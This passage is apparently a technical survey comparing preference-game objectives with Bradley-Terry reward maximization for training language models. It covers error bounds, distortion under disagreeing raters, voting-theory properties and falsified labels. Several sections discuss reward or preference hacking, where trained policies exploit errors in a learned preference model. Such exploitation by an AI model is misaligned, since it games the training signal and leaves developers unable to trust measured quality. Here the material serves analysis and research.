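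For two responses that are equally likely at the start, the formulas are easy to solve. If the first response wins with probability p, the game sets its log-odds to (p − 1/2)/β, and reward maximization sets them to log(p/(1 − p))/β. Near an even split, the reward version is about four times as sensitive at the same β. Developers tune the penalty separately for each objective, however, and Munos and colleagues ended up with β = 0.05 for reward maximization and 0.008 for the game. With those values the order reverses:

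| Share of the first response | p = 0.51 | p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Either objective, no penalty | 100% | 0% |
| Reward maximization, β = 0.05 | 69% | 31% |
| Preference game, β = 0.05 | 55% | 45% |
| Preference game, β = 0.008 | 78% | 22% |

So the strength of the penalty can matter more for smoothness than the choice of objective.

Scores have one weakness that win probabilities avoid. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that under the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in one preference can greatly change another. Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time and nobody has compared A with C. The fitted scores for A and C are then equal. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, the scores imply that A beats C 91% of the time. A preference model that predicts win probabilities directly doesn't have this constraint, although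 its prediction for A against C is still an extrapolation.

### Which responses people compared

Munos and colleagues' second argument is that fitted scores depend on which responses are sampled. It rests on a proof that the best Bradley-Terry fit always matches each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. A different sample can change these averages, and therefore the scores, even if no rater has changed their mind.

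The earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, illustrates this. With equal sampling, all three responses get the same score. If A instead makes up half of the sampled responses, and B and C a quarter each, C's average win rate rises to 54% because it is compared with A more often. A stays at 50% and B falls to 46%. The fitted scores are then about 0.17 apart, with C highest, so without a penalty the reward maximizer always gives C.

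Language models could easily produce a sample like that, because they often phrase the same answer in several ways. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as a problem of clones. Bradley-Terry fitting behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks candidates by their average result against the others, so near-copies of one answer can change the scores of the rest. In the cycle, two paraphrases of A would have the same effect as sampling A twice as often. The minimax winner doesn't have this problem. Khalaf and colleagues say that exact copies split the original's probability and leave everything else unchanged.

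A short calculation shows why a preference model can escape the dependence on sampling. Take a pair with true win probability p that makes up a fraction w of the data. If the model predicts q, the pair adds

−w · (p · log q + (1 − p) · log(1 − q))

to the training loss. The best prediction is q = p for any w above zero. Sampling a pair more often makes it count for more, but doesn't change the right answer.

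This proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit every pair independently, and w above zero for every pair. If a pair never appears, its term vanishes and every prediction for it is equally good, however much data there is on other pairs. When Bradley-Terry scores describe the preferences exactly, the reward model doesn't depend on the sampling frequencies either, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses. The preference model's advantage is therefore limited to preferences that no such scores can fit.

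Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with approximate models or finite data, "the learned preference model may still depend on the data distribution", since its accuracy depends on how much data it has in each region. They still expect it to depend on the data much less than a reward model does. After training on 92,820 comparisons of summaries, their preference model agreed with human raters on about 78% of test pairs, and a reward model of the same size agreed on about 76%. This test can't show whether they are right, because the pairs came from the existing human dataset, not from policies that had trained against either model.

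*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) is more cautious, describing a learned preference model as only locally accurate and often poor on unfamiliar responses. It gives this as a main reason for the KL penalty. A minimax winner can overfit its sample even without a neural network. Khalaf and colleagues computed one directly from human votes on LMArena, a public leaderboard for AI models, and found a gap of roughly 6 percentage points between its win rates on those votes and on held-out votes. A version designed to do well under any mix of prompt languages reduced the gap to about 2 points.

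The choice of pairs can also affect how satisfied people are on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this effect in terms of worst-case utility.

### The reward-hacking remark and the summarization test

Munos and colleagues mention "the potential to avoid reward hacking" in their review of earlier work, but they offer no theorem or dedicated experiment to support the claim. The best support is a variant of their method in which people judge each new pair of responses during training. Munos and colleagues note that this avoids any bias from an approximate preference model, but their experiments used a learned model.

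The task was to summarize Reddit posts. All policies started from the same reference policy and trained for 10,000 steps. The baseline was trained against the reward model, and the other policies against the preference model. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model not used in training, then judged 2,000 comparisons for each pair of policies, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The next table shows how often each game-trained policy beat the reward-trained baseline. The last column uses the training preference model with the KL penalties included.

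| Policy | PaLM 2 Large | Training measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (m = 0) | 48.9% | 74.1% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.125 | 59.8% | 76.9% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.25 | 51.9% | 75.2% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.375 | 56.1% | 74.4% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.5 | 50.1% | 66.1% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.0% |
| Nash-MD, m = 0.75 | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Best response to the starting model (m = 1) | 14.8% | 16.7% |
| Nash-EMA, final policy, slower average | 32.0% | 53.1% |
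| Nash-EMA, final policy, faster average | 46.8% | 64.0% |

Munos and colleagues say that the comparison was not meant to show that either approach is superior. The two approaches relied on different learned models, whose quality affects the result. The baseline also beat the reference policy 99.0% of the time, more often than any game-trained policy did.

The comparisons among the game-trained policies are cleaner, because those policies share a preference model and a penalty. With PaLM 2 as judge, Nash-MD at m = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2% of the time, about as often as it beat the baseline. Self-play roughly tied with the baseline. In this experiment, replacing the reward model with a preference model and training through self-play made no measurable difference until the opponent also included a little of the starting model.

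The best-response policy probably did poorly because it never got close to a best response. On the training measure it got 93.3% against the reference policy, the lowest figure of any trained policy, although this was exactly what it was training to maximize. Once a policy beats a weak opponent almost every time, nearly all its answers have win probabilities close to 1, which leaves little signal for further improvement. Munos and colleagues instead suspect preference hacking, brought on by overfitting to the one opponent. But a policy that exploited the preference model should score well with that model and poorly with PaLM 2, and this one scored poorly with both.

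Self-play looks more like exploitation. Its win rate against the baseline was 74.1% on the training measure but 48.9% when judged by PaLM 2, an outside judge, and all the other game-trained policies also did worse under PaLM 2. Some of the drop may come from the KL penalties in the training measure, or from differences between PaLM 2's judgments and those of the human raters. PaLM 2 judged only the finished policies, so the results can't show whether quality rose and then fell during training.

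## One modelling error given to both objectives

When a learned preference model P̂ defines a preference game, the worst case is taken only over rival policies, with P̂ held fixed. A rival may give any response, but P̂ still sets the payoffs, including any wrong ones. If P̂ overrates a response, the rival can use it too, and the policy may then have to give that response more often to avoid losing. Gupta and colleagues also write down an objective that adds a minimum over all preference functions consistent with the data. Only the added minimum guards against wrong payoffs.

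To see what the choice of objective does on its own, it helps to give both objectives the same mistake.

### Two bounds for small errors

The game's guarantee against small errors, stated earlier, takes one step to derive. If every learned win probability is within e of the truth, a policy's win rate is also off by at most e, because it is an average over pairs of responses. So for the minimax winner π̂ of the learned game and any rival π′,

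P(π̂ beats π′) ≥ P̂(π̂ beats π′) − e ≥ 1/2 − e.

*Fragility and Robustness in Mean-Payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (2020) shows for another class of zero-sum games that payoff errors of up to δ likewise lower a strategy's worst-case value by at most δ. For games in general, the usual bound is twice as large. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if estimated payoffs are off by at most e, no player at an equilibrium of the estimated game can gain more than 2e in the true game by switching strategy. The bound is 2e because the estimates may underrate the alternative by e and also overrate the current strategy by e. A preference game avoids the second error because a policy playing against itself wins exactly half the time, whatever the model predicts.

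For rewards, suppose the learned reward r̂ is within e of the true reward r for every response. Let ŷ have the highest learned reward and y* the highest true reward. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − e ≥ r̂(y*) − e ≥ r(y*) − 2e.

The reward maximizer therefore loses at most 2e. This can't be compared directly with the game's e, because the first is a difference in score and the second a difference in win probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a change in the score difference moves the win probability by at most a quarter as much, so a response within 2e of the best score wins at least 1/2 − e/2 of its comparisons with any rival. If a preference model uses the same scores, its win probabilities are off by at most e/2, so the game's guarantee is also 1/2 − e/2. The guarantees match because both objectives then pick the same response.

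Both bounds need a limit on the error everywhere, including for responses that nobody compared. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) studies how many samples it takes to learn every payoff of a game to the same accuracy, and warns that the simplest bound becomes statistically intractable as the game grows. For a single prompt with 1,000 possible responses, that kind of bound requires about 3,400 labels on each pair, or about 1.7 billion in total, to estimate every win probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Real preference models use far fewer labels because they generalize from one pair to another, but this gives no guarantee that any particular prediction is accurate. An error bound that holds only on average over the data is also weaker than the limit both bounds need.

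### Why fitted scores follow average win rates

What a fitted score does with a mistake depends on a fact about Bradley-Terry models: if every pair appears equally often in the data, the scores rank responses by their average win rate. The proof is short. Write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so that the model predicts σ(r(y) − r(c)) for the probability that y beats c. Raising r(y) slightly changes the training loss on that pair at the rate

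σ(r(y) − r(c)) − P(y beats c),

which is the predicted win probability minus the actual one. At the best fit these rates add up to zero over all opponents c, so each response's predicted wins and actual wins have the same total.

If r(y) > r(z), then y has a higher predicted win probability than z against any third response, because σ is increasing. Against each other, y's predicted win probability is above one half and z's is below. So y has the higher predicted total, and therefore the higher actual total. Responses with equal scores have equal totals.

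Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version of the result that also allows a penalty on large scores. Swamy and colleagues make the same connection informally, comparing reward modelling to picking the row of the preference table with the largest sum.

The result has limits. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) replaces σ with a curve that can have flat stretches, so a higher score no longer implies a higher predicted total. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) points out that when the data leave out some pairs, the two rankings can differ even if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

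### Three flawed preference models

The three examples below use two acceptable responses, a and b, and a bad response, h, which in truth loses to each of them 90% of the time. The best of the three is a. The preference model is right about a and b, and its mistakes all concern h.

The game uses the preference model's predictions directly. The reward model learns from labels drawn from those same predictions, with every pair equally common. In practice, a reward model and a preference model fitted to the same human labels would make somewhat different mistakes. With no KL penalty, the reward-trained policy always gives the highest-scoring response.

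| | h overrated against both | h overrated against a only | h overrated mostly against b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that a beats b (correct) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Predicted chance that a beats h (truly 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Predicted chance that b beats h (truly 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average win rates of a, b and h | 0.55, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.70 |
| Minimax winner | h | a 4/7, b 1/7, h 2/7 | a |
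| Highest fitted score | h | b | h |
| True win rate against the strongest rival: game | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| True win rate against the strongest rival: score | 10% | 30% | 10% |

When the model overrates h against both alternatives, h becomes a Condorcet winner, and both the game and the score pick it every time. Taking the minimum over rivals doesn't prevent this, because the model wrongly predicts that h beats a policy that gives a. The score is slightly more robust to this pattern of error. If a beat b more than 80% of the time, a would have the highest average win rate and the score would pick it, while the game would still pick h.

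In the middle column, only the prediction that h beats a is wrong. The true preferences are transitive, with a above b and b above h, but this error creates a cycle. The predicted margins above one half are 0.2 for a over b, 0.4 for b over h and 0.1 for h over a, so the earlier rule for three-way cycles gives a, b and h probabilities of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. The policy therefore gives h, which people dislike, about 29% of the time.

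The fitted score can't represent a cycle, so it replaces this one with a ranking. The best fit puts b about 0.14 above a and about 0.69 above h. It implies that a beats h 63% of the time, which is closer to the truth than the 40% in the training labels. Maximizing the score therefore never selects h, but it does select b, the second-best response.

Which outcome is worse depends on the measure. The game's mixture wins 36% of comparisons with a, its strongest rival, while b wins only 30%. The mixture and b tie exactly under the true preferences. But if h is harmful rather than merely dull, giving it 29% of the time could matter far more than any of these win rates.

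This weakens one of the main arguments for preference games. Representing cycles helps when raters' preferences are really cyclic, but the game treats a cycle caused by model error the same way as a real one. The false cycle also appears suddenly. As long as the model gives a more than a 50% chance against h, both objectives pick a, so an error of almost 0.4 does no harm. Once that chance falls just below 50%, the score switches to b, and the game's probability of giving h jumps from zero to about one third. A similar jump occurs with two responses near an even split.

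The game does better in the last column. The model predicts that h always beats b, which raises h's average win rate to 0.70, ahead of a's 0.60. Maximizing the score therefore selects h, which a beats 90% of the time. The game selects a because the model still correctly predicts that a beats both alternatives.

### Which errors reach the game's solution

The uniform bound explains none of these differences. In the last example the largest error is 0.9, so the bound of 1/2 − e is below zero, although the game's solution was perfect. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, prove a finer bound that weights the error in each payoff entry by how often the opponent's equilibrium strategy uses that entry. The only errors that can hurt are underrating an alternative strategy and overrating the current one.

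In a preference game the second kind cancels, again because self-play always gives one half. What remains is

P(y beats π̂) ≤ 1/2 + average over y′ from π̂ of [P(y beats y′) − P̂(y beats y′)].

A rival response can beat the policy only to the extent that the model underrates that rival against the responses the policy gives. In the example with the false cycle, the model underrates a by 0.5 against h, and the policy gives h 2/7 of the time. The product, 0.14, equals the amount by which the policy's win rate against a falls below one half. In the last example, the policy always gives a. The model overrates h against a, which is harmless, and its huge error about h against b has no effect because the policy gives neither h nor b.

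Lanier and colleagues tested the finer bound in 240 runs on simulated games. The standard bound typically overstated the true loss by a factor of 11.4, and the finer bound by a factor of 2.3. Their method concentrates its measurements on the payoffs that the equilibrium depends on, so most of the remaining error is in places where it does no harm. Training against a fixed preference model may have the opposite effect, because the policy moves towards responses that the model overrates and so gives those errors more weight. Developers also can't use the bound to detect this during training, because calculating it requires the true win probabilities.

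A better algorithm for solving the game wouldn't remove the problem. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, prove this with a learned model in which one response, the favourite, beats every other by a small margin δ and all the others tie. The favourite may be the best response, or the model may have the wrong winner for a single pair, so that a different response narrowly beats the favourite. A method that uses only the learned model can't distinguish these cases. It can do no better than to give the favourite half the time, which leaves a duality gap of at least δ in one of the two cases.

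Hosseini and colleagues also prove that their own method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, which depends on the model's average error multiplied by a measure of coverage. The method samples several responses, has a preference model compare every pair, and computes the minimax winner from those comparisons. On 100 summarization prompts, its win rate against the dataset's summaries, as scored by an outside AI judge, rose from 62.9% with one sample to 73.5% with 64. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter preference model with a 0.4-billion-parameter one made little difference.

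That is encouraging, but the test is mild. A response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand attempts appears in only about 6% of batches of 64, so the method rarely samples the kind of response that strong training can produce.

### Small errors under a KL penalty

A KL penalty changes how reward errors contribute to the loss. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward learning when no function available to the learner matches the true reward exactly. If the closest function is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, the mismatch adds a loss of order ζ²/β per round, so halving ζ cuts this loss to a quarter.

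The reason is easiest to see if we ignore the learning process. Any policy π earns exactly β · KL(π‖π_r) less penalized reward than the best policy, π_r. Because π_r is proportional to μ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), an error of at most e in the learned reward makes the log-ratio between the learned policy and π_r vary by at most 2e/β across responses. By Hoeffding's lemma, the KL divergence is then at most e²/(2β²), so the shortfall is at most e²/(2β).

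Hong and colleagues leave preference feedback to future work, but the same calculation applies to the preference game when the preference model is fixed. The penalized solution π̂ has the same exponential form, with P̂(y beats π̂) in place of the score, and its best rival uses the true P instead of P̂. With both sides' penalties counted, that rival gains at most e²/(2β) over an even result, which is the same limit as for reward maximization.

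How much this helps depends on β. The squared bound improves on the game's earlier bound of e only when e is below 2β. Munos and colleagues used β = 0.008 for their game, so the squared bound is an improvement only if every win probability is accurate to within 1.6 percentage points. For reward maximization, e must be below 4β. They used β = 0.05 there, which allows reward errors of up to 0.2.

Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that a KL penalty alone can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning a few responses get enormous undeserved scores. Errors in win probabilities can't be that large, but in the first example a predicted win rate of 60% was enough to make h the minimax winner.

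### When the model has the wrong form

The mistakes so far could have come from too little data. A Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong because no set of scores fits the preferences, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) observes that the model may not recover them in that case. In the earlier cycle, where each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time, every fitted prediction is off by 1/6, and more labels won't reduce that error. A general preference model can reduce it to zero, and the game's bound then approaches one half.

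This advantage depends on the preferences. The Bradley-Terry assumption can correct mistakes when preferences are close to transitive, as it did with the false cycle, but it creates mistakes when preferences are strongly cyclic.

The game makes its own assumption that a mixed policy's win rate is the average of its parts' win rates. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives a hypothetical counterexample with self-driving cars. Of two driving policies, 60% of people prefer the comfortable one to the fast one, so under the assumption an equal mixture would win 45% of comparisons with the comfortable policy. But a majority prefers the mixture to either policy alone, because it does acceptably on both speed and comfort. The paper also reports a similar trend in a user study. The assumption holds automatically when raters compare single responses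 from a language model, but it could fail if they judged a model's behaviour over many conversations.

### Which mistakes favour which objective

The game is safer when the model gets the best response's comparisons right and makes its mistakes elsewhere. More responses make this advantage larger. Suppose there are three weak responses like b, perhaps paraphrases of one another, and the model wrongly predicts that h always beats them. It correctly predicts that a beats h 90% of the time and each weak response 60% of the time. Then h has 3.1 expected wins across its four opponents and a has 2.7, so the score picks h, while the game still picks a.

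Fitted scores are safer when a few isolated errors affect the comparisons that determine the game's solution. With 100 responses, an error of 0.5 on one pair changes the average win rate of each response in that pair by only about 0.005. The same error can stop the best response from being the Condorcet winner and bring a bad response into the game's solution.

Neither objective helps much when the model overrates a response against nearly every alternative. A learned preference for length or a confident tone would probably cause this kind of error, since it favours the same response whatever the alternative. This kind of error is also the closest to ordinary overoptimization.

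## Raters who disagree: worst-case average utility

Even with a perfect preference model, following the majority can make people worse off on average when raters disagree, because a comparison records which response someone chose but not how much they cared. For example, 60% of people might slightly prefer one answer while 40% badly need the other.

The best theoretical result in favour of preference games is about raters who disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang prove that the minimax winner has the best worst-case guarantee on lost average satisfaction that any method can offer from one comparison per rater, and that reward maximization has a much weaker guarantee.

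### Distortion

In their model, every rater has a personal utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response, and chooses x over y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))). Each rater thus follows a Bradley-Terry model, though the population as a whole may not. The larger s is, the more reliably raters pick the response they prefer. At s = 4.6, a rater would choose a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time. Gölz and colleagues call s the temperature and write it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.

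The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people might get only half of what they could have had. If there is a KL limit, it applies to both policies. For large s, the results are:

| | Reward maximization and DPO | Preference game |
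|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | at least about s, at most about s²/4 | about s/2 |
| With a KL limit | can grow exponentially with s | about s/2 |
| Raters see some pairs far more often than others | no upper bound | about s/2 |

The first two rows assume that the two responses in each pair are sampled independently. At s = 4.6 without a KL limit, the exact formulas give 2.3 for the game and between 3.1 and 5.5 for reward maximization.

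### Why the game has a guarantee

The proof needs one inequality. Write U for average utility and let ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s, which is about 0.107 at s = 4.6. Then for any two responses,

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ s · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)).

We can check this one rater at a time. If the rater prefers x, the curve σ lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope 1/4. If the rater prefers y, σ lies below the line joining its values at −s and 0, which has slope ℓ. Since ℓ is at most 1/4, the inequality holds in both cases, and averaging over raters preserves it.

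The minimax winner π̂ wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy π* with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero for that pair, which gives

U(π*)/U(π̂) ≤ 1/(4ℓ) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

At s = 4.6 this is 2.34, so average utility is at least 43% of the best achievable. A KL limit doesn't change this guarantee, because the best policy within the limit is still one of the rival policies. With a KL penalty, the guarantee holds against every policy that is no further from the reference policy than the trained policy is.

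This argument doesn't apply to reward maximization, because the highest-scoring response has the best average result against the responses in the data but may still lose to π*. Without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues instead apply the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

### Why no method can do better

Suppose about 19% of raters get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from any other response, while the remaining 81% get nothing from a and 0.1 from each of the others. At s = 4.6, every comparison splits 50–50. Response a has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but no amount of this data can identify a. With many responses, a method would find a only by luck and would usually choose a response with 2.3 times less average utility. Shrinking the majority's utility, and the minority's share of raters to keep the comparisons even, raises this factor toward the game's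 bound of 2.34.

This argument assumes one comparison per rater. With more, a method could in principle tell which choices came from the same rater. Even then, the lower bound applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, including both reward maximization without a KL limit and the game. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results in which, under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of rater types. Developers could then optimize any measure of welfare, including ones that favour broad approval over a high average. Collecting slightly richer feedback might therefore help more than changing the objective.

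### Where fitted scores go wrong

The smallest example in which the reward method fails badly has three responses. The paper describes it in general terms, and the numbers here are for s = 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 95% of raters | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 5% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Win rate against c | 5.0% | 5.9% | – |
| Fitted score | −2.89 | −2.81 | 0 |

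Response a beats b 70% of the time. But suppose c appears in the data 100 times as often as either of them. The fit then depends mostly on comparisons with c, where b does slightly better because a few raters strongly favor it, so b gets a higher score than a.

This does no harm if the policy can give c. It does harm when the reference policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never gives c, and the KL limit is log 2, just enough to move all the weight to either a or b. The reward method then gives b nearly every time, for an average utility of 0.05, while the game gives a, for 0.21. As s grows, the minority can shrink roughly like e^(−s) and still put b ahead, which is why the distortion is exponential.

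The example is extreme because, with these numbers, c has to start at a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. If c starts at one in a million, the reward method uses its KL limit to raise the probability of c instead, and falls short of the best policy by a factor of only about 1.3. Gölz and colleagues note that the construction depends on a large mismatch between the compared responses and the reference policy. They know of no exponential failure when the two match, and they leave the true distortion in that case as an open question.

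The example with no upper bound uses a chain of responses. Three equally large groups of raters each get 1/3 from the first response. The second gives one group nothing and the other two 0.49 each. Average utility drops slightly, from 0.333 to 0.326, but the second response wins 50.7% of comparisons with the first, because one group's large loss removes fewer votes than the other groups' smaller gains add. Each later response takes everything from whichever group has the most and narrowly beats the response before it, while average utility shrinks towards zero. If raters nearly always compare neighbouring responses, the fitted scores rise along the chain, and the reward maximizer gives the last and worst response.

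### What the theorem assumes about the data

All of these bounds assume unlimited comparisons and a positive chance of comparing every pair. In the chain, for instance, the game avoids the last response only because it also uses the win rates of distant pairs, which the data almost never contain.

For n raters who each make one comparison, the game's guarantee weakens by roughly

(1/s) · √(log(mn)/(n · q²)),

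where m is the number of responses and q is the probability of sampling the rarest one. With 1,000 equally common responses, q² is one in a million, so the bound needs well over a million comparisons for a single prompt before it means anything. If a response never appears in the data, q is zero and the bound says nothing. The theorems also treat each prompt separately, so they don't cover a preference model that generalizes from one prompt to another.

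The same proof shows what a learned model's errors would cost. If every learned win probability is within e of the truth, then

U(π̂) ≥ 4ℓ · U(π*) − 4e/s.

At s = 4.6, errors of up to 0.1 can lower average utility by as much as 0.09. This loss is small if the best policy reaches 0.9, but it cancels the whole guarantee if the best policy reaches only 0.2. As before, the error limit has to hold even for pairs that nobody compared.

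This is strong evidence that the game handles disagreement better when both methods know the population's preferences. But neither method is exploiting a mistake in a learned model, so the result isn't evidence about overoptimization.

### Merging groups and copying responses

The minimax winner is also well regarded in voting theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* traces the idea to Kreweras and says Fishburn later studied it systematically. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Brandl and Brandt (2020) with showing that it is the only randomized voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms. These conditions include respecting unanimous preferences and ignoring irrelevant alternatives, and no ordinary ranking rule can meet all of them.

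*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) lists population consistency as a useful property, along with choosing a Condorcet winner when one exists. Population consistency means that a policy that is a minimax winner for two separate groups of raters is also one for the merged group. This holds because the policy's win rate against any rival in the merged group is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups, which are both at least one half. Average win rates, and so fitted scores, have the same property if both groups compare the same pairs equally often. The paper warns that adding regularization may change which of these properties hold.

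*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies games whose payoff is a function of the win probability rather than the win probability itself. A broad class of these functions still leads to the Condorcet winner. But this result requires payoffs that treat the two players symmetrically, which several preference models in current use don't guarantee. For example, a model might give x a 60% chance of beating y but, when the order is reversed, give y a 50% chance of beating x. This breaks the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1.

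Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the minimax winner, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that adding a near-duplicate can, however close it is to the original. Suppose responses a and b tie, and the policy gives each half the time. If a paraphrase of a is added that narrowly beats both, the minimax winner gives the paraphrase every time, and b drops from half the time to never.

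The same survey describes a proof that a fitted reward model can rank a response above one that every rater prefers to it. This can happen when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. It never happens when each response has its own freely adjustable score.

### What a minimax winner doesn't guarantee

Under the minimax winner, a response can lose probability because it became more popular. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The minimax winner then gives each response a third of the time. If 5% of raters move A from just below B to just above it, A beats B 65% of the time, but the minimax winner gives A only 29% of the time. C gains probability because it beats A. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a failure of monotonicity, a basic requirement that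 reward maximization without a KL penalty does meet.

Both objectives fail two other tests that Kim and colleagues propose. A response's probability can fall below even a small fraction of the share of raters who rank it first, and there is no limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Choosing a random rater's favourite would pass both tests, but nobody can compute that rule from pairwise win rates alone, because populations with different favourites can produce the same win rates. Kim and colleagues' method estimates which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons and sets the policy's probabilities accordingly, which makes it less able to select a Condorcet winner.

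A good average can also hide a badly served group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the game's bound covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person used for training and held-out ratings used to measure utility. For six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they computed the distortion of the worst-served group:

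| Policy | Worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Minimax winner for everyone | 1.28 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Policy that depends on group membership | 1.08 |

The minimax winner raised the population's average utility but lowered it for several groups, so its worst-case average utility was lower than that of a policy that didn't use the data. The group-based policy avoids this by ensuring that no fixed policy does much better with any group, but it requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. The study didn't include a reward-trained policy, so it doesn't show whether the game's theoretical advantage appears with real ratings.

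Brodkey and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a minimax winner's average utility can fall below that of the best single policy. The gap is at most (1/(4ℓ) − 1) · R, where R is the average utility if everyone got their own favourite, minus the average utility of the best single policy. At s = 4.6, the bound is 1.34R. If everyone shares a favourite and the KL limit allows it, R is zero and the minimax winner does as well as the best single policy.

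### Leaders, followers and several criteria at once

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that preparing for the worst rival is more pessimistic than maximizing reward, and that it isn't clear this is the right goal for a language model. Several recent proposals still use a game but change its rules.

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026), a leader gives a response, then a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a KL penalty, the leader has no reason to randomize and picks the response with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose 40% of raters rank the responses A, B, C; 35% rank them B, C, A; and 25% rank them C, A, B. The minimax winner gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, while the leader always gives A.

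That makes the leader consistent, but C beats A 60% of the time, so the leader is no longer guaranteed to win at least half the time, and the distortion proof, which relies on that guarantee, no longer holds. The leader's choice can also change abruptly. If the 40% and 35% groups swapped sizes, it would switch from A to B.

In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the follower beat both the reward-trained and game-trained policies, while the leader roughly matched the game-trained one. The follower has the advantage of seeing a draft before it responds. It also trains against a learned preference model, so it could learn to exploit that model's mistakes about each draft.

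When responses are judged on several criteria, the minimax theorem no longer holds. Suppose one criterion, brevity, always favours the shorter answer and another, detail, always favours the longer one. A policy that gives short and long answers equally often wins 25% of comparisons on brevity against a rival that is always short, and 25% on detail against one that is always long. No other policy can guarantee more on both criteria. But if the rival commits first, the policy can copy it and win 50% on both. The order of play therefore matters, and the argument that let Swamy and colleagues replace two players with one no longer applies.

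*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Blackwell winner, a policy that does as well as possible against the worst combination of rival and criterion. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the rival close to the reference policy. The rival's best reply then has an exact formula, and the worst criterion for each prompt is the one with the lowest value in a short list. As a result, only one policy needs training, and no adversary is required.

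Zhang and colleagues found that splitting an AI judge's overall verdict into separate criteria reduced preference cycles but didn't remove them. Their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models beat every baseline on instruction following and general chat. The tradeoff is a narrower guarantee, which mainly covers rivals near the reference policy and still depends on the judge being right.

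## Deliberately false labels

So far we have assumed that raters answer honestly, even when they disagree. But some raters may lie, for example if someone pays them to vote for every answer that mentions a product. Researchers call this adversarial feedback, though they also use "adversarial" for a quite different problem.

In online learning, an adversary chooses the preferences, which can change from round to round, and the learner has to do well on them. In data corruption, the true preferences stay fixed and the adversary falsifies some of the labels. The learner then has to do well on the true preferences, which it may never see.

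An online guarantee that allows for changing preferences doesn't protect against false labels. Suppose people prefer response *a* to a bad response *h* 90% of the time, but an adversary reports in every round that *h* wins. A learner that always gives *h* then meets the guarantee with no regret, because no other choice would have won more of the reported comparisons.

### Preferences that change

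The online results come from dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. In Dudík and colleagues' contextual version, the learner also sees a context, such as a prompt, and tries to do as well as the best of N candidate policies. Their simplest algorithm runs two copies of a no-regret method against each other. With K possible responses, its total regret over T rounds grows roughly like √(KT log N), even if an adversary picks the context and the preferences in every round. But they calculate regret from the preferences the adversary picks, so the bound doesn't cover regret under the true preferences if those are different.

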